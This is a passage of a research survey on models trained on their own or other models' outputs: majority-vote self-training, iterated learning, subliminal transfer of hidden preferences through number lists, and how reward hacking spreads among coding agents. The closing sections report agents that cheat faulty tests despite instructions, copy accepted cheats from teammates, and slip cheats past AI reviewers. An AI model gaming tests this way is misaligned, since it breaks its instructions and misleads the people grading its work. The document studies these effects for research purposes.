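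Yan and colleagues' method rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5 percent of the samples and leads the next by more than 12.5 points. In the example, the wrong answer has enough support but leads by only 5 points, so the method rewards neither answer. It still penalises rare answers that the model generated with above-average uncertainty. If this removed all the scattered answers, the two leaders would hold 53 and 47 percent, so the method would still reward neither. A wrong answer that starts with 60 percent and a clear lead passes the test, and training reinforces it as before.

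With 32 samples per question, abstaining raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2025 score from 16.8 percent under ordinary majority training to 26.9 percent. With 64 samples, the gain was smaller, from 19.0 to 22.8 percent. This is consistent with abstaining mainly preventing sampling accidents, which are less common in larger votes.

Wang and colleagues use a version of this training that makes more cautious updates when the majority is weak. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B still collapsed on AIME 2025. Nearly all the pseudo-labels on those problems were wrong, and more cautious updates could not correct them.

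Ye and colleagues keep the majority vote but stop the training from acting directly on the words of the final answer. The model can then earn more reward only by changing its reasoning, which makes it harder to learn to give every question the same answer. With this method, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 67.3 percent on MATH-500, compared with 59.6 percent at the best stage of ordinary majority training and 68.3 percent when trained on the true answers. However, the method still rewards reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer.

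### Keeping or suppressing the minority

Lin and colleagues try to prevent the correct answer from disappearing while it still has support. When a question's majority keeps changing, their method gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. The correct answer in the example qualifies, and a reward of 0.1 would reduce its initial rate of decline from 0.14 to 0.12, so it would last longer but still lose. A wrong answer with the same support would get the same reward. The method also skips most updates on questions whose majority was once contested and has since become strong, which prevents both further damage and further learning.

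These changes, together with smaller rewards during the unstable period, cut the share of MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 15.6 to 24.1 percent, a difference of two or three problems out of 30.

Guo and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They train a model on the reasoning behind a majority answer and add a mild penalty if minority samples become more likely than before training. The penalty raised average accuracy from 34.4 to 36.1 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 53.7 to 54.6 percent for Qwen3-4B. If protecting minority answers and discouraging them can both help, the benefit probably doesn't come from identifying which minority answers are correct. Both methods limit how much training on the votes changes the model, and that may be enough to preserve some of what it had already learned.

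### Asking again in other words

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the pseudo-label from a source other than the samples being trained on. In one version, the model answers both a question and a reworded copy of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. This adds a little new information by showing whether an answer depends on the wording. If the two majorities differ, training pushes the model toward different answers, and it cannot settle quickly on either. But a model that misunderstands the underlying mathematics would usually give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

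In the other version, the labels come from a second copy of the model whose weights slowly follow the first copy's. The second copy starts identical and later learns whatever the first has learned, so it mostly delays the feedback. That delay can prevent a sudden collapse, because a new behavior earns no reward until the slower copy has learned it. A separately trained model would have learned different things, but its labels would help only where its mistakes differed from the first model's, and even models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

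After training on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7 percent on GSM8K with rewording, 92.4 percent with the slow copy and 89.8 percent with an ordinary majority vote. Training on the true answers gave 87.3 percent, so better labels cannot fully explain these results. Rewording also failed where the majority vote had failed badly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 10.8 percent on MMLU-Pro mathematics with rewording, almost the same as with majority training.

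### Checking the answer

A tool can supply evidence that doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model reads each sample and writes a short program to work out the answer independently. If the program's result matches the sample's answer, that sample gets extra votes, for a total of five in their best setting.

Suppose that, of 100 samples in the example, 35 are correct and 40 give the leading wrong answer, and that each sample that passes the check counts as five votes instead of one. If the check passes 40 percent of the correct samples and 10 percent of those with the leading wrong answer, the correct answer gets 14 × 5 + 21 = 91 votes and the wrong one gets 4 × 5 + 36 = 56, so the pseudo-label becomes correct. If the check passes 30 percent of each, the wrong answer still wins, 88 to 77. The checker can make many mistakes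 as long as its pass rate is higher for correct samples by enough to overcome the wrong answer's lead.

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, these checks raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8 to 20.8 percent. The checking model could solve only 1.7 percent of these problems itself, so its own math ability does not explain the gain. When the checker could not run its programs, accuracy rose only to 18.3 percent. The checks changed the majority answer on 12.9 percent of MATH-500 questions but only 5.4 percent of AIME questions, although false majorities are more common on AIME. On the hardest problems, the samples may often include no correct answer to promote, or the checker may be unable to write a program that finds the answer.

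A very weak checker, with half a billion parameters, made training less effective. It often wrote a program that just printed the sample's answer, which gave popular mistakes extra votes without testing them. The small model it helped train scored 14.3 percent on average, compared with 15.7 percent under plain majority training.

Checks helped most on a task that a tool could verify exactly. Liao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about two characters who each either always lie or always tell the truth. Training on the majority answer lowered its accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 percent. When the checker translated the puzzles into logical formulas and a solver tested them, accuracy rose to 78.5 percent.

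## What passes between models trained on one another's output?

A model that trains on its own majority answer learns only from its own samples, but developers also train models on text from other models, which may have learned from earlier ones. A mistake or a useful skill can then persist in later models after the model that introduced it is no longer used. Researchers call this process *iterated learning* when each learner learns only from the previous learner's output.

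### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyze such a chain in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They assume that all learners share a *prior*, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner updates its prior by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. If the chain can move between any two hypotheses, the chance that a late learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, regardless of what the first learner knew.

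Suppose learners must decide whether the past tense of "wring" is "wrung" or "wringed". Most English verbs are regular, so their prior for "wringed" is 80 percent. Speakers use the form they believe in 90 percent of the time, and each learner hears the verb once. A learner that hears "wrung" gives "wringed" a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.31,$$

and one that hears "wringed" gives it 0.97. A believer in "wrung" therefore produces a believer in "wringed" with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or 37 percent. The opposite switch happens only 9 percent of the time.

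| Learner | Believes in "wringed" if the first speaker believed in "wrung" | Believes in "wringed" if the first speaker did too |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 37% | 91% |
| 2nd | 57% | 86% |
| 3rd | 68% | 83% |
| 5th | 77% | 81% |
| 10th | 80% | 80% |

The chain stops at the prior because Bayes' rule is consistent on average. If speakers hold each hypothesis h as often as the prior predicts, data d appear with their expected probability P(d), and

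$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h),$$

so the next learners hold each hypothesis equally often. More data only delay the drift. If every learner hears the verb three times, 11 percent of first learners and 61 percent of tenth learners switch to "wringed", but the chain still ends at 80 percent.

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. With an 80 percent prior, they adopt whichever form they hear, and the two forms end up equally common. With a 95 percent prior, they choose "wringed" even after hearing "wrung", so "wringed" takes over completely. A language model at a low temperature is more like this kind of learner, so its chains may not reproduce its prior exactly.

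Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the drift in chains of people, each of whom learned from the previous person's answers how one quantity depended on another. Whatever relationship a chain started with, it became a rising straight line within four learners.

### What language models drift towards

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains of prompts to estimate models' priors, which such chains gradually reveal. Other chains pass along whole texts. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model that repeatedly reprocesses its own text at temperature zero usually settles on one version or a short loop. Because the model receives only the latest version, any text that recurs must start a loop, but the loops could have been long. In *Lost Before Translation*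 (2026), people read either an original text or one passed through 100 AI retellings. The retellings filtered the information in ways readers could miss or even prefer.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained language models in a chain of ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Every copy started with the same weights, so changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. With Llama 2 7B, the share of regular verb forms in English rose from 62 to 87 percent. Rare irregular verbs changed first, with "wrung" becoming "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten. The rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32 percent of their variety, compared with 88 percent for the most common quarter.

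Guo and colleagues scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A chain that started from artificially regular text ended at almost the same level, 0.33. A developer who checked only the first few generations would have thought the training was working.

Keeping the 70 percent of each generation's passages that a larger model rated highest prevented the decline, while keeping a random 70 percent did not. With selection by rating, the score ended at 0.48. The ratings measured whether a reader could recover facts from a passage, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Guo and colleagues attribute the benefit to pressure to communicate, but the larger model also added knowledge from outside the chain, which could have helped by itself.

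Chains of learners can even improve when each learner gathers its own evidence. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved about as much as individuals who had unlimited lives.

### When a student outdoes its teacher

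A student can also do better than its teacher without any new evidence, depending on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20 percent wrong at random, so that 80 percent of the labels are right for every type of review. A student that learns general patterns rather than memorising each review will give the right label a probability of about 0.8. It will then be right every time if it always answers with the more probable label.

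Now suppose that the teacher's errors are all on sarcastic reviews, which it takes literally. The student learns to repeat these errors because every sarcastic review it trains on has the wrong label, and it ends up 80 percent accurate like its teacher. The two teachers are equally accurate, but only the first one's mistakes disappear in its student. Those mistakes return if the student samples its answers, because it then gives the wrong label 20 percent of the time.

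In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied *weak-to-strong training*, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The stronger models usually outperformed their weaker teachers but did worse than models trained on correct labels. A strong model may already be capable of much of what a task requires, so that even faulty labels are enough to show it what to do. But it is also better at learning its teacher's systematic mistakes.

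How a student model combines answers from several teachers affects which errors it learns. *TallyTrain* (Achanta and Reed, 2026) studied *federated distillation*, in which models train on private data and share only their predictions about a common set of examples. Ten image classifiers each trained on a different, uneven mix of photographs from 100 categories. They also trained on 10,000 labelled public photographs and, in some versions, on one another's predictions for those photographs.

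| What the classifiers shared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0% |
| A probability for every category | 31.8% |
| Only their first choice | 33.2% |

Votes helped slightly where probabilities did not, which Achanta and Reed attribute to poorly trained classifiers that were confidently wrong. A vote limits the damage from one overconfident peer. If two classifiers give "fox" 0.55 and "wolf" 0.45, while a third gives "wolf" 0.99, the average probability favours "wolf" with 0.63, but "fox" wins the vote two to one.

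### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can pick up more from its teacher than the training text appears to contain. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could acquire another's preference for an animal from lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

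1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A copy of the same model, without the prompt about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The experimenters ask this student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on one million such lists from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama 3.1 8B student named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

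Shared starting weights can explain this difference. For example, a teacher and a student might both start as a model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, set to zero. The model's output on number tasks is $w_1 + w_2$, and its liking for cats is $w_1$. If the teacher comes to like cats, so that $w_1 = 1$, its output on number tasks also rises to 1. The student trains only to match that output. Since both weights affect the output equally, training raises each to 0.5, which gives the student half of the teacher's liking for cats. In a different model, where the liking for cats is $w_1 - w_2$, the same training would leave that liking at zero.

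The argument extends to large models if the changes are small. Let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that converts changes in the weights into changes in the output. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, a training step of size η changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

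$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. This does not guarantee that every trait passes on, because part of a change may have no effect on the outputs in the training data.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a teacher model and its student must share a starting point for the student to pick up the teacher's preference from numbers the teacher wrote. They used small Pythia models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. The control students learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

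| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require shared initial weights, but they make it much stronger in Pythia. The pattern was less clear between OLMo models, where the median rise was 2.1 points when the models shared only their initial weights and 3.4 points when they shared only their training text. The medians also leave out students that did not beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than these medians.

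In some models, much of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. In earlier tests on chat models, similar changes nearly eliminated the effect.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. The preference passed on only when this addition was neither too simple nor too complex, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the prompt differed from the one used in training. Qwen normally named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. A student trained with Qwen's default prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving model named them in up to 50.4 percent of answers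 with that prompt, but in at most 19.9 percent with a ChatGPT prompt and 13.1 percent with an empty one. However, Tang and colleagues found subliminal learning in Pythia even when they trained every weight, so it is not just an artefact of LoRA.

Researchers also disagree about why some traits pass to students and others do not. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that produces the trait when added to the model's internal state. Preferences that the experimenters could not produce this way, such as those for raccoons and frogs, did not pass to students. Tang and colleagues saw a similar correlation but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of the teacher's preference.

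The transferred change can affect more than the text a student writes. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a student was used to process the prompts for an image generator, and the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often. Useful abilities can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original score of 26.6 percent. Checking training text for mistakes therefore cannot fully control what a student learns, especially when teacher and student are versions of the same model.

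### Training on a group's pooled text

On the internet, many models' outputs mix together and become training data for the next versions. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated this with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. The models in each group started as identical copies, and each trained on a different random slice of Wikipedia text. The models then wrote new text, which the experimenters pooled, shuffled and divided among them as training data for the next round. The experiment ran for ten rounds.

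Hodel and West measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The single model did best at first because it alone was trained on all the real text, but it then deteriorated rapidly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best. With models almost three times as large, the single model deteriorated faster and the best group size rose to 16.

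Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from its own text but can still learn something new from the text of a model that saw other articles. But splitting the data among 16 models also means that each trains on only a sixteenth of the faulty text in each round. In further tests, neither the smaller amount of data nor the number of models fully explained the result. The experiment also gives little support for calling the decline a collapse of knowledge, because it measured perplexity, which is how well a model predicts Wikipedia's wording, and did not test whether the model's statements were true.

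Fresh data counteract the drift in a different way, by reintroducing what the models have lost. Suppose that in the chain where learners hear "wring" three times, each learner has a 10 percent chance of learning from the original speaker, who believes in "wrung", instead of from its predecessor. The eventual share of "wringed" then falls from 80 to 48 percent. When Hodel and West replaced 10 percent of the generated text with real text in every round, the single model benefited most. Larger groups still did better in the long run, so differences between the models still helped even with fresh text.

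### Agreement with nothing to correct it

Differences between models disappear if each one trains to match the others. Achanta and Reed tested this with ten classifiers that sorted photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The classifiers trained alone for 1,500 rounds, then also trained to match the group's votes on pictures from outside those categories, for which they had no useful labels. Their accuracy peaked at about 50 percent and then fell to about 25 percent, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

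No label is correct for a picture of a lamp when the choices are cat, ship and truck. The classifiers can agree to call it a ship, but this convention is arbitrary, and learning it changes weights they also need to recognise real ships. As in majority-vote training, a group can agree more while becoming less accurate.

| Training of the ten classifiers | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Alone | 47.8% |
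| Matching votes on outside pictures | about 25% |
| The same, with the votes phased out after 200 rounds | 48.4% |
| Votes on outside pictures, plus 2,000 labelled photographs | 57.3% |
| Votes on 2,000 relevant photographs, with labels | 64.5% |
| The same, with the classifiers' weights averaged every 200 rounds | 71.9% |
| Averaging weights every 200 rounds, without votes | 54.6% |

Phasing out the votes prevented the collapse but left the classifiers hardly better than if they had never communicated. Using 100,000 unlabelled pictures instead of 10,000 made no difference. Labels helped, because they pushed the classifiers to change shared answers that were wrong.

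But labels alone were not enough for eight small language models that trained on their shared predictions of the next token as well as the true one. Their accuracy fell from a peak of 18.4 percent to 15.4 percent, and their perplexity rose from 127 to about 10,000. Achanta and Reed suggest that the models' votes on rare words were mostly noise, and that the models learned to predict this noise with confidence. Averaging the models' weights from time to time raised accuracy to 23.0 percent. Averaging passes on what each model has learned from its private data, which a list of votes cannot do, but it requires models with the same architecture.

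### Learning from a peer's correct answers

Mutual training can improve every member of a group if a program can check their answers. In *Be My Tutor*, Byeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) paired versions of Qwen3-8B that were strong in different sciences. The two models took turns as student and tutor. The student answered a question eight times, and the tutor criticised the attempts. The student then reread each attempt alongside the criticism and one of its own correct answers, if it had any. Training moved the probabilities it gave without this extra help closer to those it gave with it.

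In all three pairs, both models improved in both of their subjects. The table averages the scores across the pairs.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Alone, with rewards for correct answers | 59.7% |
| Alone, rereading attempts beside a correct one | 59.3% |
| The same, with a peer's criticism | 62.8% |

Most of the gain therefore came from the verified answers, and the peer tutor added about three and a half points. The tutor also kept models from getting worse at their best subject, which happened in three of six cases when models reread their attempts on their own.

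Byeon and colleagues allowed a model to tutor only if its scores were close to the better model's in both subjects. Criticism from models that failed this test turned right answers wrong 2.4 times as often as criticism from models that passed. Even in the failing model's stronger subject, it did so 1.4 times as often. If one model scored 100 in the first subject and 70 in the second, and another scored the reverse, both would fail. By this rule, the models with the most to teach each other are too unreliable to tutor.

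*CoRE* (Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the vote-scoring method of the same name, trains models to learn from such differences. Two models attempt a problem separately. If either succeeds, both try again, usually with a hint that contains part of the correct solution but not the answer. A model that failed the first time earns a bonus for succeeding on the second attempt. If the stronger model solves 70 of 100 problems, the weaker one solves 60, and 50 of these are the same, then together they solve 80. The gain over the stronger model is the 10 problems that only the weaker one solves. This gain would vanish if hints made both models solve the same problems, even as each model improved, so the method also rewards them for reasoning in different ways.

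For 92.1 percent of the problems in a mathematics set, at least one of two small Qwen models found the correct answer after training on 1,000 problems. This figure overstates how useful the pair would be, because a user without the answers would not know which model to believe. On harder competition problems, a majority vote among three models scored 81.2 percent.

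## How do working practices spread among AI agents on a team?

Agents on a shared project read one another's code, notes and messages, and can pick up a colleague's working habits without being trained on that text. Researchers have measured this best for a bad habit called *reward hacking*. Developers train and grade models with measures that only stand in for what they want. As Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, models therefore learn strategies that score well but that nobody intended. For example, a model graded on whether its program passes a set of tests might write one that passes without doing its job.

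Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking passes between agents. The study ran 17 experiments, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance. Agents running six commercial models made 20,111 submissions, one per agent per round, and about 80 percent came from gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Each agent was told not to tamper with the tests or work around them, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its code pass that test.

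Agents on a team could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, a program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so code that cheated was labelled "accepted" and honest code was labelled "rejected".

### What one accepted example does

In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

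That gap probably overstates the influence of the example, because the teams sorted themselves into the two groups. A problem that tempted agents in the first round would tempt them again in the second, whatever was in the record. Real incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but those agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

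Vaid avoided this problem in another experiment by choosing how many accepted cheats the record contained. The table gives the share of agents that then cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single accepted example can turn a minority practice into the usual one. Suppose that 16 copies of gpt-4.1 each cheat 9 percent of the time, independently of one another. At least one copy cheats in 78 percent of teams. If that copy's code then appears as an accepted example, and agents cheat 86 percent of the time after seeing it, the average cheating rate across all teams rises from 9 to about 69 percent in one round. The practice can spread this way from one agent, whereas committed minorities in the naming games had to reach a critical size.

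Across ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to 93 percent. The effect appeared in all five OpenAI models and in two small open models that Vaid tested separately. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Coding agents can pick up cheating from code they see accepted, though how often they do varies with the model and the examples. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated, then showed the small models' accepted code to 14 other models. With five examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74 percent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16 percent and GPT-5.5 in almost none. With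 examples from the other, whose trick looked less like ordinary project code, Opus 4.7 cheated in 15 percent. GPT-5.5 cheated more, in up to a quarter of cases, when its first attempt failed and it could try again.

### Approval or reward?

According to Vaid, acceptance signals what the group tolerates. People break rules more readily after seeing others break them and receive approval, and an "accepted" label in a shared record might affect agents the same way. But agents might simply infer what will pass. Comparing accepted with rejected cheats cannot separate these explanations, because "accepted" means both that the cheat was approved and that it worked.

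The next table breaks the effect into parts, using results for gpt-5.6-luna from three experiments. The "acceptance sentence" is the statement, given to agents, that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence, working alone | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat, with neither label nor sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
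| A cheat labelled accepted, without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A cheat without a label, with the sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Most of the rise from 6 to 96 percent came without any sign of approval. An agent can still learn the method from an unlabelled cheat and run the visible tests to check that it works.

Three results support the view that agents infer what will pass grading. The acceptance sentence greatly increased cheating among agents that had no colleagues to follow. Cheating barely changed when the cheating agent recommended its approach in the team chat (53 of 84 agents, compared with 54 without the message). That message gave a peer's approval but no new information about the grading. Finally, when agents saw six honest teammates whose code had all failed, 14 percent cheated, although copying the group would have meant staying honest.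 None of the agents with an empty record cheated.

Other results are hard to explain by reward alone. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 copied it from a teammate, but only 72 of 84 copied it from themselves, although both versions gave the same evidence about what passes. In another experiment, the record included a note that the test was faulty. The note reduced cheating from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1, from 61 to 32 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, even though the cheat would still have passed.

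These results suggest that agents treat acceptance mainly as evidence of what the people who set the task will allow. A colleague's approval matters much less than the grading system's. Vaid also looked for a sense of permission inside Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 matched an agent working alone and 1 matched an agent told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 when the cheat was labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it had no label, but the margins of error overlap.

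### Warnings, reviewers and audits

If acceptance suggests permission to cheat, an honest colleague might be able to correct that impression. In one experiment, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, the record included one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

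Warnings worked much less well when the system had labelled the example of cheating as accepted. After the same warning, 82 percent of agents cheated if the example had this label, compared with 20 percent if it was unlabelled. The warning's location also mattered, and one that an honest agent left in the record above its own code had almost no effect.

Withdrawing approval helped only partly. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalising the agent responsible, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with the verdicts of an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This rate is hard to interpret on its own, because 33 percent of agents in the first team experiment cheated with nothing to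 copy. But the results for unlabelled cheats make it plausible that agents still learn a method from a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Approval can also sway a reviewer. Hu and colleagues had separate models decide whether to release a program, and these reviewers blocked most of the cheats. But most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

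### How far a habit travels

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether a cheat spreads beyond a small team. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent.

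Only six of the 191 agents, about 3 percent, could see the planted cheater's code, so most of the 11 percent that cheated must have done so for another reason. Seeing honest neighbours fail is a likely reason, given the experiment with six failing teammates. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. This is strong evidence that cheating spread locally, although neighbours in the same network may also have faced the same temptation. Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in networks with random links and 26 percent in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

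Cheating could carry over to a new problem, but mostly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second when its record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that models playing ten word games in a row, with a memory of the earlier games, almost always cheated again once they had cheated. But the models that cheated once may already have been the most inclined to cheat.

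Hu and colleagues work out when a rare cheat will spread from one agent to the next. Suppose a small share x of the accepted programs are cheats and each agent reads k accepted programs before writing its own. The chance that it reads exactly one cheat is about kx. If it then cheats with probability θ, and agents that see no cheats pass honestly with probability u, the next share of cheats is approximately

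$$x' = \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

With five examples, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.625 and the cheat dies out. On harder problems, where u is 0.25, the multiplier is 2 and the cheat spreads. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, honest programs generally diluted the cheats across the full set of problems, but cheating on hard problems sometimes grew after the original cheater had left. In one such chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying the cheat also became more common and more persuasive.

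### Do good practices spread too?

Honest work was at a disadvantage in Vaid's experiments because the automatic labels accepted only cheating programs (u is zero in the formula). Honest solutions do better when they can pass. Hu and colleagues had a model combine programs from one cheating agent and three honest ones into a final program. When an honest program had also passed the tests, the final program almost never contained a cheat. To test fairly whether approval helps good practices spread, researchers could label an honest report of the fault as accepted and see whether more agents then reported it.

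Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, gave good and bad practices a more equal chance of spreading. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. Agents gained nothing by copying their group and lost every point they gave away. Chen also replaced the real history with scripted ones that showed different customs. The table shows how many more points agents then gave to the member of their own group than to the member of the other.

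| Model | Groups had favoured themselves | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models copied fairness and generosity to outsiders as readily as favouritism, but Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity and hardly any favouritism. These agents got no reward for following a custom, so their behaviour is better evidence that norms influence agents than Vaid's labels are. A good custom can also sustain itself. Without a script, gpt-6-astra agents split the points evenly from the start, so they saw only even splits and kept making them.

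When one member of a group won a prize and shared it, agents changed how they treated that member but not the rest of the group, so a single good deed did not create a custom. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat was enough to create one, perhaps because it also solved a problem the agents were stuck on. A public response from the group had more effect. After two members mistreated a gpt-5.6-terra agent, it favoured its own group by 2.3 points if nothing followed, 6.1 if the two apologised and 9.3 if the rest of the group reprimanded them.

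News of punishment can also encourage good behaviour. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) had models choose a supplier under an environmental rule that made honest purchases more expensive. When the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined, compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. News that a peer had escaped an audit clearly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models. News of a fine may signal a norm, but it also makes punishment seem more likely, so this experiment does not separate the two explanations either.

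Agents often struggle to work out good practices that nobody states. *NormGym* (2026) tested whether a newcomer could complete a task while following a group's unstated rule. Claude Opus 5 did both in 55 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 percent, but Sol's rate rose to 91 percent when the experimenters told it the rule. For eight rules that Sol had mastered, the experimenters made every other agent share an irrelevant habit, with no penalty for ignoring it. Sol never mistook the habit for the rule, so it was not simply copying whatever was common.

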